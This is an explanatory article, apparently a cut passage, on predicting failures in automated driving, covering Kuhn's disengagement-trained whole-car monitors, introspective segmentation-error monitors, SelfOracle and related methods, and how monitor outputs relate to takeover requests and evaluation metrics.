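# Predicting failures in autonomous driving: whole-system and module-level monitors, and how to combine them into one takeover decision

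## What is a driving failure, and what is a takeover request?

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that can do the whole task of driving a road vehicle, including watching the road, for long stretches without human help. In June 2026, a United Nations vehicle forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Such systems still make mistakes. One way to limit the harm is to add a monitor, a separate program that runs beside the driving software and estimates whether that software is failing or about to fail. A useful monitor warns early enough for the car to slow down or hand control to a human before a mistake does damage.

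Some monitors estimate the chance that the car as a whole is about to fail. Others estimate the chance that one part of the software, such as the part that recognises pedestrians, is wrong. *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (Kuhn, 2022), a dissertation from the Technical University of Munich and the carmaker BMW, presents monitors of both kinds and sketches a framework that uses all their probabilities to make one decision to call a human driver, but it tests the framework's components separately. How can a car turn probabilities of different kinds of failure into one decision to hand over control? Would that decision catch more real failures than the best single monitor, early enough and with few enough false alarms?

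### From the camera to the brakes

A car is driving at 40 km/h along a street of parked vehicles. A pedestrian is about to cross from behind a delivery van, and only her head and one shoulder are visible above the van's bonnet.

Many driving systems handle such a scene with a chain of separate stages, or modules. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) lists the usual ones as localisation, perception, prediction, planning and control, and gives Baidu's Apollo and Autoware as examples of such systems. The sensors first record the street. The camera captures the pedestrian as a small patch of pixels, and the lidar, which measures distances with laser beams, returns a few points from her shoulder. The localisation module combines satellite positioning, motion sensors and lidar to work out where the car is.

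Perception then turns the raw recordings into a description of the street, usually in two ways. Object detection draws a box around each road user and labels it with a class, such as "pedestrian" or "car". Semantic segmentation labels every pixel in the image, so that road, pavement, van and person appear as coloured regions. The car can use this denser description to find the free road surface ahead.

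The prediction module estimates where each detected road user will be over the next few seconds. Here, it might predict that she will step out at walking pace. Planning computes the car's path and speed, which here means braking early and leaving room on the van's side. Control converts the path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

Each stage depends on the output of the stage before it. If the detector misses the pedestrian, the prediction module can't predict the pedestrian's path, and the planner sends the car past the van at full speed. This is why Kuhn regards perception as the most critical place for failures. He notes that some methods can generate provably safe paths in real time, but the guarantee holds only if the car perceives its surroundings perfectly.

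An end-to-end system replaces the chain with one neural network that takes in sensor data and directly outputs driving commands or a future path. In the van scene, such a network may never produce a box around the pedestrian, so if the car does not slow down, an engineer cannot easily tell whether the network missed her or misjudged what she would do. Modular systems make it easier to find where a failure began. They also have separate modules for a module-level monitor to check, which a single network does not obviously provide.

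### Module failure, system failure and disengagement

A module failure is an output that is wrong by that module's own measure, whether or not it affects the driving. For object detection, a common measure is intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. The evaluator sets a threshold, and a box that scores below it counts as an error. For segmentation, the evaluator can check whether each pixel's label is correct.

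A system failure is a state in which the car cannot safely continue driving itself, whichever module caused it. Annotators cannot label this state on an image. A crash proves that a system failure happened, but as Kuhn points out, the car was probably already driving unsafely some time before the impact.

Either kind of failure can occur without the other. Suppose the segmentation module labels the top edge of the van as "building" and the detector classes the pedestrian as a cyclist. Both outputs are wrong, but the planner still has an obstacle in the right place, so the car slows and she crosses. Now suppose the van hides her completely. Segmentation labels every visible pixel correctly, the detector finds every visible road user, and the planned path keeps clear of all of them. Then she steps out a few metres in front of the car, and it cannot stop in time.

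Arguably, a good planner would have slowed where somebody might be standing, so whether a module failed here depends on the measure chosen for each module. Kuhn writes that a system failure typically has one or more module failures behind it. That leaves room for exceptions such as the hidden pedestrian, and it does not mean that most module failures endanger the drive. Cheng and colleagues argue that no single module gives a complete picture of the danger, because the danger depends on how the modules' outputs relate to each other and change over time.

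Researchers need recorded examples to predict system failures, and they mostly use disengagements as a stand-in. A disengagement is the end of automated driving, either because the system gave up control or because a human took it. Kuhn trained his whole-car monitors on disengagements from six months of BMW test drives. Test cars already carry safety drivers, so each intervention labels a moment as a failure without extra work. Disengagements that the driver starts are especially informative because they mark situations in which the car would have kept driving.

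Disengagements are an imperfect stand-in for failures in both directions. Some disengagements have nothing to do with danger. California used to make companies report every deactivation of autonomous mode during testing, including "precautionary or routine interventions", according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Final Statement of Reasons*. Counts from that period are a poor measure of how often cars failed. Under regulations the state adopted on 28 April 2026, companies must instead report cases during testing in which the driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation keeps the system from reliably doing its share of the driving (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

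A system failure can also happen without a disengagement, most obviously when nobody is at the wheel. California blocked Waymo's robotaxis from its freeways in late 2026 after some had driven through construction zones, as CBS News reported in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Cheng and colleagues avoid this problem by working in a simulator and counting only collisions of the monitored car. Collisions are unambiguous, and a simulator can produce as many as an experiment needs, but counting only collisions leaves out every unsafe moment that doesn't lead to one.

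### Why the software fails

Kuhn gives three reasons a module can fail even when its hardware is intact. First, the model may be imperfect (epistemic uncertainty). In his example, a bicycle on the roof of a car confuses a network that has learned cars and bicycles only separately. A head above a van's bonnet could cause the same problem. More training data or a better model would remove the error. Second, the input may be ambiguous or corrupted (aleatoric uncertainty). If a raindrop on the lens covers a pedestrian, no model can detect the pedestrian from that image. Third, the input may be unlike anything in the training data (out-of-distribution), as when a system built for motorways, with no animals in its training set, encounters a deer.

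The borders between these categories are not sharp. Kuhn concedes that enough data could arguably resolve any uncertainty, but finds it more useful in practice to accept that some will remain. He excludes out-of-distribution input from his own monitors because, he argues, it can make any model fail and detecting it has little to do with the particular model. His results therefore don't cover cases like the deer, which may well be what a passenger worries about most.

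None of the three directly measures failure. A network can give a high score to a wrong answer, and a car can get through a scene safely even when its modules output high uncertainty.

### Two meanings of "black box"

Papers on this subject often describe a monitor as "black-box", and the phrase runs together two separate choices: what the monitor predicts, and what it may see. The prediction can concern a system failure or a module failure. The view can be anything from very narrow to almost complete:

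- **Sensors and motion only.** One of Kuhn's monitors uses nothing except speed, steering angle, forward and sideways acceleration, and the rate at which the car turns.
- **The planned path.** The plan shows where the car is about to go, and a change in it can take seconds to show up in the car's motion.
- **All messages between modules.** The monitor by Cheng and colleagues receives the detected obstacles, their predicted paths, the car's own planned path and the control commands.
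- **The inside of a network.** Here the monitor has access to a network's internal values, or can run the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and measure how far the answers spread.

A monitor can pair almost any prediction target with any view of the system. Cheng and colleagues predict collisions, which are system failures, from a wide view of the modules' messages. In early work that Kuhn describes, Zhang and colleagues predicted the errors of individual vision programs from features of the input image alone, and found, for instance, that strong brightness contrasts made errors more likely. Kuhn also describes how Michelmore and colleagues predicted simulated crashes by switching off random parts of an end-to-end network. The labels "black-box" and "white-box" would obscure these differences.

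In its narrower, more useful sense, black-box failure prediction means predicting system failures from the car's inputs and behaviour, without modelling its internal modules. Component-level failure prediction means predicting the failures of one module. In the van example, a black-box monitor might give a high failure probability because driving on similar streets at similar speeds has often ended in an intervention, even though the monitor doesn't represent the pedestrian. A component-level monitor for segmentation would mark the pixels along the van's front edge as probably misclassified. Both kinds of monitor can use introspection, which here means training a monitor on the recorded mistakes of the system or module it watches.

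### Who can take over

A warning helps only if someone is there to act on it. SAE International, an engineering association that writes vehicle standards, sorts driving automation into levels 0 to 5, of which only levels 2 to 5 matter here.

At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the human is still the driver. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) holds the driver responsible and requires them to supervise the system throughout. At Level 3 the car does all the driving within its intended conditions, and the human may attend to other things but must respond when the car asks. SAE International's *J3016* (2016) notes that a Level 3 system can keep driving for at least several seconds after such a request. At Levels 4 and 5 the system must be able to bring the situation to a safe end by itself, without relying on a passenger to respond. A human can still help from a distance, and Kuhn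 discusses remote driving as an option for autonomous taxis.

A takeover request is the car's signal that a human should take control. *Automated Driving*, SAE International's summary of the levels, uses the term "request to intervene", and *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping on motorway-like roads, uses "transition demand". The regulation distinguishes planned events, such as the exit at which the motorway section ends, from unplanned ones, such as road works, bad weather, missing lane markings and a load falling from a truck. A monitor is useful for the unplanned events, since a map is enough to announce an exit.

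The warning, the request and the disengagement are three different events. A monitor outputs a number, a rule compares that number with a threshold and may issue a request, and automated driving ends only when control passes to a person. A high number need not lead to a request. If the monitor raises the alarm two seconds before the car would reach the van, a car travelling at 40 km/h has only about 22 metres left, so braking is far better than asking a passenger who is reading to take over. Kuhn cites a simulator study in which inattentive drivers took up to 40 seconds to regain full control.

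### How to score a monitor

Before counting a monitor's hits and misses, an evaluator has to set the prediction horizon, which is how far ahead the monitor should predict. Cheng and colleagues call a moment *t* unsafe if a collision follows within *H* seconds (0 < *t*(collision) − *t* ≤ *H*), and they set *H* to three seconds. They took this figure from research on seat belts that tighten before a crash, and they acknowledge that three seconds may not be enough to prevent one. The lead time is how long before the failure a particular warning comes.

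Imagine, then, a monitor that judges 10,000 separate moments of driving, of which 100 come shortly before a failure. The numbers are invented.

| | Failure follows | No failure follows |
|---|---:|---:|
| Warning | 80 | 495 |
| No warning | 20 | 9,405 |

Recall is the share of real failures that the monitor flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of safe moments that it wrongly flags, here 495 of 9,900, or 5%. Precision is the share of warnings that precede a failure, here 80 of 575, or about 14%. Even with high recall and a low false positive rate, about six in seven of the monitor's warnings would be false.

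The reason is that failures are rare. On a test set of 5,000 unsafe and 5,000 safe moments, the same recall and false positive rate would give 4,000 correct warnings and 250 false ones, a precision of 94%. Accuracy, the share of all judgements that are right, is even less reliable. It is just under 95% in the table, but a monitor that never issued a warning would reach 99%. Anyone who publishes accuracy or precision should therefore also report the proportion of failures in the test data.

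Recall and the false positive rate both depend on the threshold, since a lower threshold catches more failures but raises more false alarms. Cheng and colleagues cap the false positive rate, at 5% in one of their settings, and compare the recall that different monitors reach under the cap. Another way to compare monitors is to plot recall against the false positive rate for every threshold, which gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe moment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. The area is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

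The area under the curve depends only on the ranking of a monitor's scores. Halving every score would turn a predicted 40% into 20% but leave the area unchanged. Calibration measures how well predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. When a calibrated monitor predicts a 10% chance of failure, a failure follows about one time in ten. Neural networks are not automatically calibrated. Kuhn observes that a typical network's class scores are not real probability estimates, and that the usual training objective pushes the network towards the highest possible score for its chosen answer. A single monitor can work without calibration because an engineer can tune its threshold on recorded drives. Adding or averaging the outputs of two monitors is riskier, because a score of 0.3 may correspond to quite different chances of failure in each.

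## How can a failure be predicted from the behaviour of the whole car?

When a safety driver takes over a test car, the recordings include the seconds before the takeover. Kuhn used more than 2,500 such recordings to build a black-box monitor for the whole car. Its classifiers are neural networks that learned to distinguish driving that ended in a disengagement from driving that did not.

### From test drives to a failure probability

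The BMW cars drove in a prototype automated mode on city streets and motorways around Munich, in rain, snow, fog and sunshine. Kuhn extracted 2,549 disengagements from the recordings and kept the ten seconds before each one. A car at 50 km/h covers almost 140 metres in ten seconds, so any earlier, the obstacle that caused the trouble could still be far away. He also drew an equal number of ten-second sequences at random from driving without disengagements. Together the sequences total about 14 hours.

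Some patterns that precede a failure unfold in a second or two, and a classifier given ten seconds at once might miss them. Kuhn therefore cut each sequence into overlapping samples. The recordings contain ten measurements per second, so a three-second sample has 30, and each sample starts a tenth of a second after the previous one. Every sample gets its sequence's label, "failure" or "success". He tried samples of one to five seconds for the first classifier, and three seconds worked best.

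The labels are crude, because a sample that ends seven seconds before a disengagement counts as a failure even if the car was driving well at the time. The classifier is trained to distinguish that sample from ordinary driving, so it may learn a difference that has nothing to do with the disengagement.

For the simplest input, the classifier is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries information forward from one time step to the next. Its last layer outputs a score between 0 and 1 for each class, and Kuhn uses the score for "failure" as the failure probability. A new one arrives ten times a second. Bumps in the road make the raw values jump, so he averages the last 30:

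*P*(smoothed) = (*P*(*t*) + *P*(*t* − 1) + … + *P*(*t* − 29)) / 30

The averaging removes false alarms but delays real ones. If the raw probability jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 and stays there, the average takes about 1.5 seconds to pass 0.5, during which a car at 40 km/h travels about 17 metres.

### Motion, images and plans

Kuhn trained separate classifiers on three kinds of input. The LSTM just described uses only five measurements of the car's motion, such as its speed and turning rate. On average, the cars began to brake about six seconds before a disengagement and slowed noticeably in the last three seconds. The turning rate also became more erratic, and leaving it out reduced accuracy by 4.3%, more than leaving out any other measurement.

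This classifier relied heavily on speed. The failures it missed happened at speeds more than 50% higher, on average, than the failures it caught, and most of its false alarms came when a car was driving slowly. It also made mistakes on left turns, possibly because a car slowing for an ordinary left turn produces much the same measurements as one slowing because it can't find a way through.

Camera images show what the car is slowing for. Kuhn takes the current frame and the frames from one, two and three seconds earlier, converts them to grey and subtracts each earlier frame from the next. The three difference images become the colour channels of one image, in which moving objects stand out and the unchanging road almost disappears. In one recorded failure, another car cuts in from the right at a junction. It appears as a light patch in the second difference image and blocks the road in the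 third.

ResNet50, an image network that had already learned to recognise general shapes from over a million photographs, classified these pictures best. Kuhn retrained only its last ten layers because a large network can memorise a data set this small. Heat maps of the image regions that most influenced its decisions highlighted traffic lights and cars ahead.

The third input is the planned path. Ten times a second, the car plans 30 points to reach over the next three seconds. In steady driving, each plan largely continues the previous one. When the planner can't settle on a way past an obstacle, successive plans start to conflict. The car carries out only a little of each plan before a new one replaces it, so it can still be driving straight while its plans swing from side to side. If the detector finds the pedestrian's head behind the delivery van in one frame and loses it in the next,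 the plan might alternate between stopping short of the van and driving past it while the car is still doing 40 km/h.

In one of Kuhn's recordings, for example, the car plans a move into the left lane but doesn't make it, so each new plan needs a sharper turn. Finally it plans to stop, and the safety driver takes over. Across the whole data set, a measure of how much the planned path bends averaged around 25° in undisturbed driving and over 45° in the last four seconds before a disengagement. Plans before a disengagement were also shorter, averaging 30.9 metres against 34.2.

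An LSTM made better predictions when it received the planned points of each path (area under the ROC curve of 0.87) than when it received only the path's bend and length (0.78). The path classifier beat the motion classifier when the disengagement was at least three seconds away. Closer to the disengagement, the motion classifier was slightly better, because the conflict in the plans had begun to affect how the car moved.

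### Averaging the three probabilities

The classifiers made different kinds of mistakes, so Kuhn combined them. He takes the plain average of their outputs:

*P*(fused) = (*P*(motion) + *P*(images) + *P*(path)) / 3

Outputs of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6 would average 0.6, which he then smooths as before. Unequal weights did not noticeably improve accuracy.

This is called late fusion, because each classifier makes its own prediction and only the predictions are combined. Early fusion instead trains one network on all the inputs together. Such a network could learn patterns that span several inputs, such as a swerving plan at a particular kind of junction. Kuhn chose late fusion partly because a joint network might use only the images. Late fusion also lets an engineer add a new input without retraining the existing classifiers, and see which input triggered the alarm.

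Not all of the original recordings contained planned paths. Kuhn added another month of driving and ended up with 2,624 disengagements, again matched with an equal number of undisturbed sequences. The results below come from that larger set.

| Input to Kuhn's monitor | Accuracy | Area under ROC curve | Time per prediction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Motion | 78.8% | 0.852 | 3.8 ms |
| Planned paths | 79.6% | 0.872 | 5.9 ms |
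| Images | 85.1% | 0.915 | 59.5 ms |
| Motion and paths | 81.1% | 0.883 | 9.7 ms |
| Motion and images | 88.2% | 0.953 | 63.3 ms |
| Images and paths | 88.8% | 0.956 | 65.4 ms |
| All three | 89.1% | 0.956 | 69.2 ms |

Half the test sequences end in a disengagement, so guessing would score 50%. Images contribute the most, and adding either of the other inputs raises the score by at least three percentage points. Adding the third makes little further difference. Kuhn tested on a tenth of the data, or about 260 sequences with a disengagement and 260 without, so the 0.3-point gap between the last two rows is a difference of one or two sequences.

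The fused monitor flagged over 86% of failures seven seconds before the disengagement, with a false positive rate below 15%. Seven seconds is the earliest point the experiment could measure, because each sequence lasts ten seconds and the first full sample takes up three of them. The monitor may work earlier, but Kuhn did not test this.

These figures are easy to confuse with older ones from the same project. *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues, 2020) used the car's motion and the number of objects it had detected to predict failures up to seven seconds ahead, with an accuracy of more than 80% on three months of BMW data. The next version, *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* (2022), combined motion and camera images and reached more than 85% accuracy seven seconds ahead, with a false positive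 rate of 20%.

That two-input version produced the "better than 85 percent" reported in TUM's press release *AI recognizes potentially critical traffic situations seven seconds in advance*. In the release, Eckehard Steinbach, who supervised Kuhn's dissertation, says the method's advantage is that "we completely ignore what the car thinks". This is less true of the later version, which uses planned paths, because a plan is a fairly direct record of what the software is about to do.

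### How good is 86% at seven seconds?

A false positive rate of 15% is high for an alarm that might interrupt a passenger. If Kuhn's random sequences are typical of undisturbed driving, the alarm would be on for about nine minutes of every trouble-free hour. In the earlier example of 10,000 moments, 100 of which come shortly before a failure, a monitor with 86% recall and a 15% false positive rate would give 86 correct warnings and 1,485 false ones, so about one warning in 18 would be correct.

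A false alarm is much less disruptive if the car responds by driving more carefully instead of calling a human. As future work, Kuhn suggests that the car switch to a more cautious driving mode when the failure probability crosses a threshold, and that the monitor then check whether the probability falls.

It is also unclear what the classifiers have learned. The fused monitor is nearly as accurate seven seconds before a disengagement as it is just before one, which is odd if it works by detecting the start of a failure. It may partly be recognising difficult places. Kuhn drew the undisturbed sequences at random, and the cars in them were driving considerably faster on average, which suggests more open road and fewer junctions. A classifier could score well on such data by distinguishing busy junctions from empty roads. The abstract of *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving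 Using Late Fusion* supports this interpretation, as it describes the image model as detecting "generally challenging situations such as crowded intersections".

Knowing that a junction is difficult is still useful, but a map of past disengagements might provide much of the same warning. A harder test would match each failure with failure-free drives through the same junction at a similar speed. Kuhn's random sampling doesn't do this. All his data also come from one fleet in one region, so they are weak evidence of how well the monitor would work in another city.

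The fused monitor misses around 10% of disengagements, and Kuhn found no clear pattern in the cars' speed or steering in those cases. He expects some failures to remain unpredictable, such as when a pedestrian suddenly steps into the road. A monitor can learn that pedestrians are likely at a certain kind of junction, but not when one will step out.

### Failure as disagreement

Before Kuhn, researchers had defined failure by comparing the car with another driver, either a second network or a human.

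*Arguing Machines* (Fridman, Ding and colleagues, 2017) compared the steering of Tesla's Autopilot with that of a second neural network, trained on 420 hours of Autopilot driving. The network receives video of the road and outputs a steering angle. The monitor limits both angles to ten degrees either way and scales them to lie between −1 and 1. It adds up the differences over one second, or 30 video frames, and reports a disagreement if the sum exceeds a threshold. The best threshold was 10, which corresponds to an average gap of about 3.3 degrees.

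They tested this on data with 6,500 disengagements. Given one second of driving, the monitor predicted with 90.4% accuracy whether a disengagement would follow within five seconds. In the abstract, 90.4% is instead the share of disengagements the monitor caught among those that human annotators had labelled as challenging. The first description fits better with the main text, which gives an average error rate of 9.6% over evenly sampled periods with and without a disengagement. The disengagement periods also include the second after the handover, when the human may already be steering, which could make the task easier.

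The method did not transfer well to BMW data, where Kuhn's rebuilt version was 56.6% accurate, not much better than guessing. City driving is a more likely explanation than a poor second network, whose average steering error of 1.2 was close to the original's 1.1. On a motorway there is usually one sensible steering angle, but at a junction a network that isn't given the route may predict a different angle from the car's even when the car is driving correctly. The method can also miss a failure when both systems make the same mistake.

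Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, used human driving as the standard. They first trained a network to predict a human driver's speed and steering-wheel angle from video and the car's recent motion. A failure occurs when the network's choice differs from the human's by at least a set amount in either respect:

|angle(human) − angle(network)| ≥ *T*(angle), or |speed(human) − speed(network)| ≥ *T*(speed)

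A second network then learned to predict whether this would happen within the next two seconds. The data, about 150,000 driving sequences from Switzerland, was split into three equal parts. One trained the driving network, another trained the failure predictor, and the last tested both. The failure predictor needed separate data because the driving network makes unusually few mistakes on the data it learned from, so those mistakes would be a poor guide to its failures on new roads.

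To measure the benefit, Hecker and colleagues supposed that a human could drive only part of the time, for example 25%. They compared handing over the quarter of scenes that the predictor ranked most dangerous with handing over a quarter at regular intervals. The "safety gain" was 19% when a failure meant a difference of 5 degrees or 2 km/h, 65% for 7 degrees or 3 km/h, and 154% for 10 degrees or 5 km/h.

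A gain of more than 100% can't be a simple reduction in failures, but the reported numbers make sense as a comparison of the failures that remain. On that reading, regular handovers leave 75% of the failures, while the predictor leaves about 63% under the strictest definition of failure and 30% under the loosest. Hecker and colleagues suggest that the strict definition gives worse results because it counts small, meaningless variations in human driving as failures.

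The predictor also did better than a method that asked for help whenever the driving network was most uncertain. But nobody took over during this test. The calculation counted the handed-over scenes as safe, which assumes a human who is always ready and never makes a mistake.

A difference from the human driver is not necessarily dangerous either. The driving network failed most often at intersections, partly because it had no information about where the driver wanted to go. If the human turns left and the network would have driven straight on, both choices may be safe. Kuhn's disengagements are rarer and more expensive to collect, but each one records a time when the driver decided to end automated driving or the car's own safety checks required it.

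### Monitors for end-to-end networks

An end-to-end network has no separate modules to check, so its monitors predict failures from the images it receives, the parts of those images that influence its output, or how much its output varies.

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2019) introduced SelfOracle, which needs no recorded failures. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. The autoencoder trains only on images from normal driving, so it rebuilds familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly. The reconstruction error is the average squared difference between the pixels of the original and rebuilt images. SelfOracle smooths this error over several frames so that one odd frame does not set off the alarm.

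SelfOracle also uses normal driving to set the threshold. It fits a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive values, to the errors from that driving. The engineer then chooses an acceptable false alarm rate. For a rate of 1%, the threshold is the value that only 1% of the fitted distribution exceeds.

The experiments tested three steering networks, trained to drive in good conditions, on three tracks in a driving simulator. In most of the 72 test runs, the simulator gradually added darkness, rain, snow or fog, and some cars left the road or hit something. An alarm counted as correct only if it came more than four seconds before the accident. SelfOracle predicted 77% of the accidents, up to six seconds ahead, with a false alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions.

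SelfOracle's false alarm rate was higher when the weather changed. Using one of the better autoencoders with a steering network called DAVE-2, and a target false alarm rate of 5%, it caught 76% of accidents. It raised false alarms in 4% of safe periods in normal conditions and 13% in changed conditions, where only a third of its alarms preceded an accident. Lowering the target to 1% reduced false alarms in changed conditions to 6% of safe periods, but also reduced the share of accidents caught to 55%.

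A monitor that measures how unfamiliar an image is can be expected to raise such false alarms, because heavy rain looks unfamiliar even when the car is handling it well. SelfOracle would probably also give no warning about the pedestrian hidden behind the delivery van, because a street with parked cars and a van looks ordinary. It works best on input unlike the training data, such as the deer on the motorway, which Kuhn leaves out of his method.

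ThirdEye, as described in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), uses the driving network's attention maps, which mark the parts of an image that matter most for the network's output. It turns each map into a suspicion score, either by averaging the map's pixels or by passing the map through an autoencoder and measuring the reconstruction error. A score above a threshold triggers the alarm. In principle, this could reveal a failure in an ordinary-looking scene, for instance if the network is steering by a shadow instead of the lane marking. But unlike SelfOracle, ThirdEye needs access to the inside of the network.

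*Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) uses a similar idea, but its monitor does learn from recorded mistakes. Saliency maps also show which pixels influence a network. The monitor is a second network that learned to predict the steering network's error from these maps. When errors of more than five degrees were counted as unsafe, it detected failures better from the maps than from the camera images.

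Uncertainty is another possible warning sign. *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues, 2019) uses Bayesian neural networks, whose weights are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers. Each run draws new weights and can give a different steering angle. To estimate uncertainty, the monitor measures the share of runs whose angle is close to the one the car has chosen.

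One example is a car with an obstacle straight ahead. Half the runs might steer left and half right, both of which are safe, but a controller that takes the average would drive into the obstacle. Almost none of the runs steer close to that average, so the monitor would flag the decision.

The number of runs determines how precise this share is. To be within a margin *θ* of the true value, with a chance of error of at most *γ*, the monitor needs more than

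*n* = ln(2/*γ*) / (2*θ*²)

runs. For a margin of 0.05 and a 5% chance of error, that means 738 runs for every image, which is a lot for a moving car. Cheaper versions use fewer runs or a handful of separately trained networks. Kuhn tried five steering networks on the BMW data and used the spread of their answers as the failure score. The accuracy was 63.1%, better than the rebuilt version of *Arguing Machines* but far below the classifiers that had learned from real disengagements. As with two arguing machines, all five networks can confidently agree on a bad decision.

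These experiments all used networks that turn camera images into a steering angle. A larger end-to-end model that outputs a future path gives a monitor more information. Kuhn's path classifier needs only the sequence of planned points, so in principle it should also work on such a model if someone has recorded enough of that model's failures.

### What the monitor learns from a safety driver

Those failures are hard to collect. Kuhn needed months of driving by a whole fleet to train his monitor, and he acknowledges that smaller projects would struggle to do the same. Other researchers also can't easily check the results. *Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, a paper on the path classifier, used BMW's recordings because no public data on disengagements were available.

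The recordings also go out of date. They contain the failures of one version of the driving software, and an update may fix some of these and introduce others. Retraining the monitor then requires recordings of new failures, which take longer to collect as the software improves. SelfOracle avoids this problem because it needs only normal driving, but it therefore has no direct information about what makes the car fail.

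A more basic problem is that Kuhn's monitor predicts interventions, not all of which prevent a crash. A nervous safety driver may take over at every crowded junction where a relaxed one would wait, so the monitor learns a mixture of their habits. Nobody knows what would have happened without the takeover, so even a perfect score would not show how many crashes the monitor could prevent.

Kuhn's data also mix manual disengagements with automatic ones, which can happen because another vehicle is too close or the car's confidence in a detected object is too low. Predicting an automatic disengagement can give the driver several extra seconds, but the car would have alerted the driver anyway. Kuhn reports one accuracy for both kinds and leaves predicting manual disengagements separately to future work, so his results do not show how well the monitor works when the car would not have disengaged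 on its own.

Finally, the monitor gives a probability without a cause. Hecker and colleagues' predictor could likewise flag a scene as hazardous, but it was often hard to work out why. Late fusion helps a little, because a remote operator can see whether the images or the planned path raised the probability. Kuhn suggests also giving the monitor the car's list of detected objects and their predicted movements, which would mean partly giving up the black-box approach. Without that information, a high score on the street with the delivery van could show the operator that trouble was likely, but not that the detector had lost the pedestrian.

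## How can the failure of a single module be predicted?

A monitor can only tell that the detector has lost the pedestrian by checking the detector itself. Training examples are easier to get for a module monitor than for a whole-car monitor, because any labelled data set can be used to find a module's errors, without waiting for a safety driver to intervene. However, each module needs its own monitor and its own definition of an error.

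### Signals from the segmentation network itself

A segmentation network gives every pixel a raw score for each class. The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

*P*(*c*) = exp(*z*(*c*)) / Σ exp(*z*(*k*))

Here *z*(*c*) is the raw score for class *c*, and the sum runs over all classes *k*. If a pixel on the edge of the delivery van has raw scores of 4 for "van", 2 for "pedestrian" and 1 for "road", its softmax scores are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The simplest monitor uses the highest softmax score as the network's confidence and flags pixels where that score is low.

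This takes almost no extra computing, but the confidence scores are often too high. One remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the raw scores by a constant before the softmax. With a constant of 2, the 0.84 in the example falls to 0.63. An engineer picks the constant that makes confidence match accuracy on labelled images. But two pixels with identical raw scores will get the same confidence whatever the constant, even if only one is classified correctly.

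Other monitors measure how much several predictions for the same image differ. The predictions can come from one network with random parts switched off (Monte Carlo dropout) or from several separately trained networks (a deep ensemble). Suppose five networks give one pixel "pedestrian" scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. The variance is 0.136, which is high given that the maximum for scores between 0 and 1 is 0.25. If all five scores were 0.9, the variance would be zero even if no pedestrian was there.

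### Learning from recorded pixel errors

Kuhn instead trained a monitor on the segmentation network's past mistakes. The network, DeepLabV3+, has an encoder that condenses the image into a grid of features and a decoder that turns those features into a class for each pixel. Kuhn trained the network on about 16,000 street images from A2D2, a public data set from German cities, labelled with 38 classes. He then ran it on another 16,000 images and compared its predictions with the true labels to make an error map for each image, with a 1 for every wrong pixel and a 0 for every correct one.

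Next, he froze the encoder and attached a second decoder, which learned to predict the error maps. For each pixel of a new image, the original decoder outputs a class and the second outputs a failure score. Like Hecker and colleagues, he kept the monitor's training images separate from the network's. When labelled images are scarce, the same images can be used to train both, but the monitor then learns from errors that may not be typical of those on new roads.

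Fewer than a tenth of the pixels were errors, so Kuhn made each error count ten times as much in training. This helps the decoder learn from rare failures, but it also inflates the scores. Even a perfectly trained decoder would give a pixel with a 5% chance of being wrong a score of about 0.34. The pixels' ranking by score stays the same, but the scores need correcting before they can be used as probabilities.

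Kuhn compared the methods on 4,000 test images by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. A monitor that guessed at random would score about 0.06, because the network got 6% of pixels wrong.

| Monitor | All classes | Cars | Pedestrians |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dropout, ten runs | 0.373 | 0.350 | 0.576 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.408 | 0.360 | 0.637 |
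| Introspection | 0.440 | 0.452 | 0.553 |
| Introspection and dropout | 0.467 | 0.464 | 0.597 |
| Introspection and ensemble | 0.479 | 0.497 | 0.608 |

The dissertation's abstract reports a gain of more than 7% over earlier methods, which matches the percentage-point difference between the ensemble with introspection and the ensemble alone. Introspection alone was 3.2 points better than the ensemble and 6.7 points better than dropout, the same gains that *Introspective Failure Prediction for Semantic Image Segmentation* (Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues, 2020) had reported. Introspection was also at least five times faster, because it adds one decoder while the other methods need five or ten full runs.

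The combination helped because the methods find different errors. Dropout and ensembles mostly flag the borders between classes, where small changes to a network alter its prediction. They miss larger patches that every version of the network gets wrong in the same way. Introspection found some of these, including a pedestrian's head in one test image.

Introspection can only recognise kinds of mistakes that appeared in its training data, so Kuhn names rare classes as its main weakness. The ensemble does better on these classes because its networks can disagree about an object none of them has learned well. Its lead on pedestrians, who fill few pixels, fits this explanation. But introspection did better on motorcycles and other small vehicles, so rarity alone can't explain the results. The test also left out seven very rare classes, including animals, so it doesn't show how either method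 would handle the deer on the motorway.

### Video and the next half-second

Kuhn gave both the segmentation network and its monitor the current image and the three before it, because a single image doesn't show what is moving. A memory component in each links the four images. He tested this on Cityscapes, a set of real street images, and on DAVID, a set of 10,767 simulated images that he created because few videos have labels for every frame.

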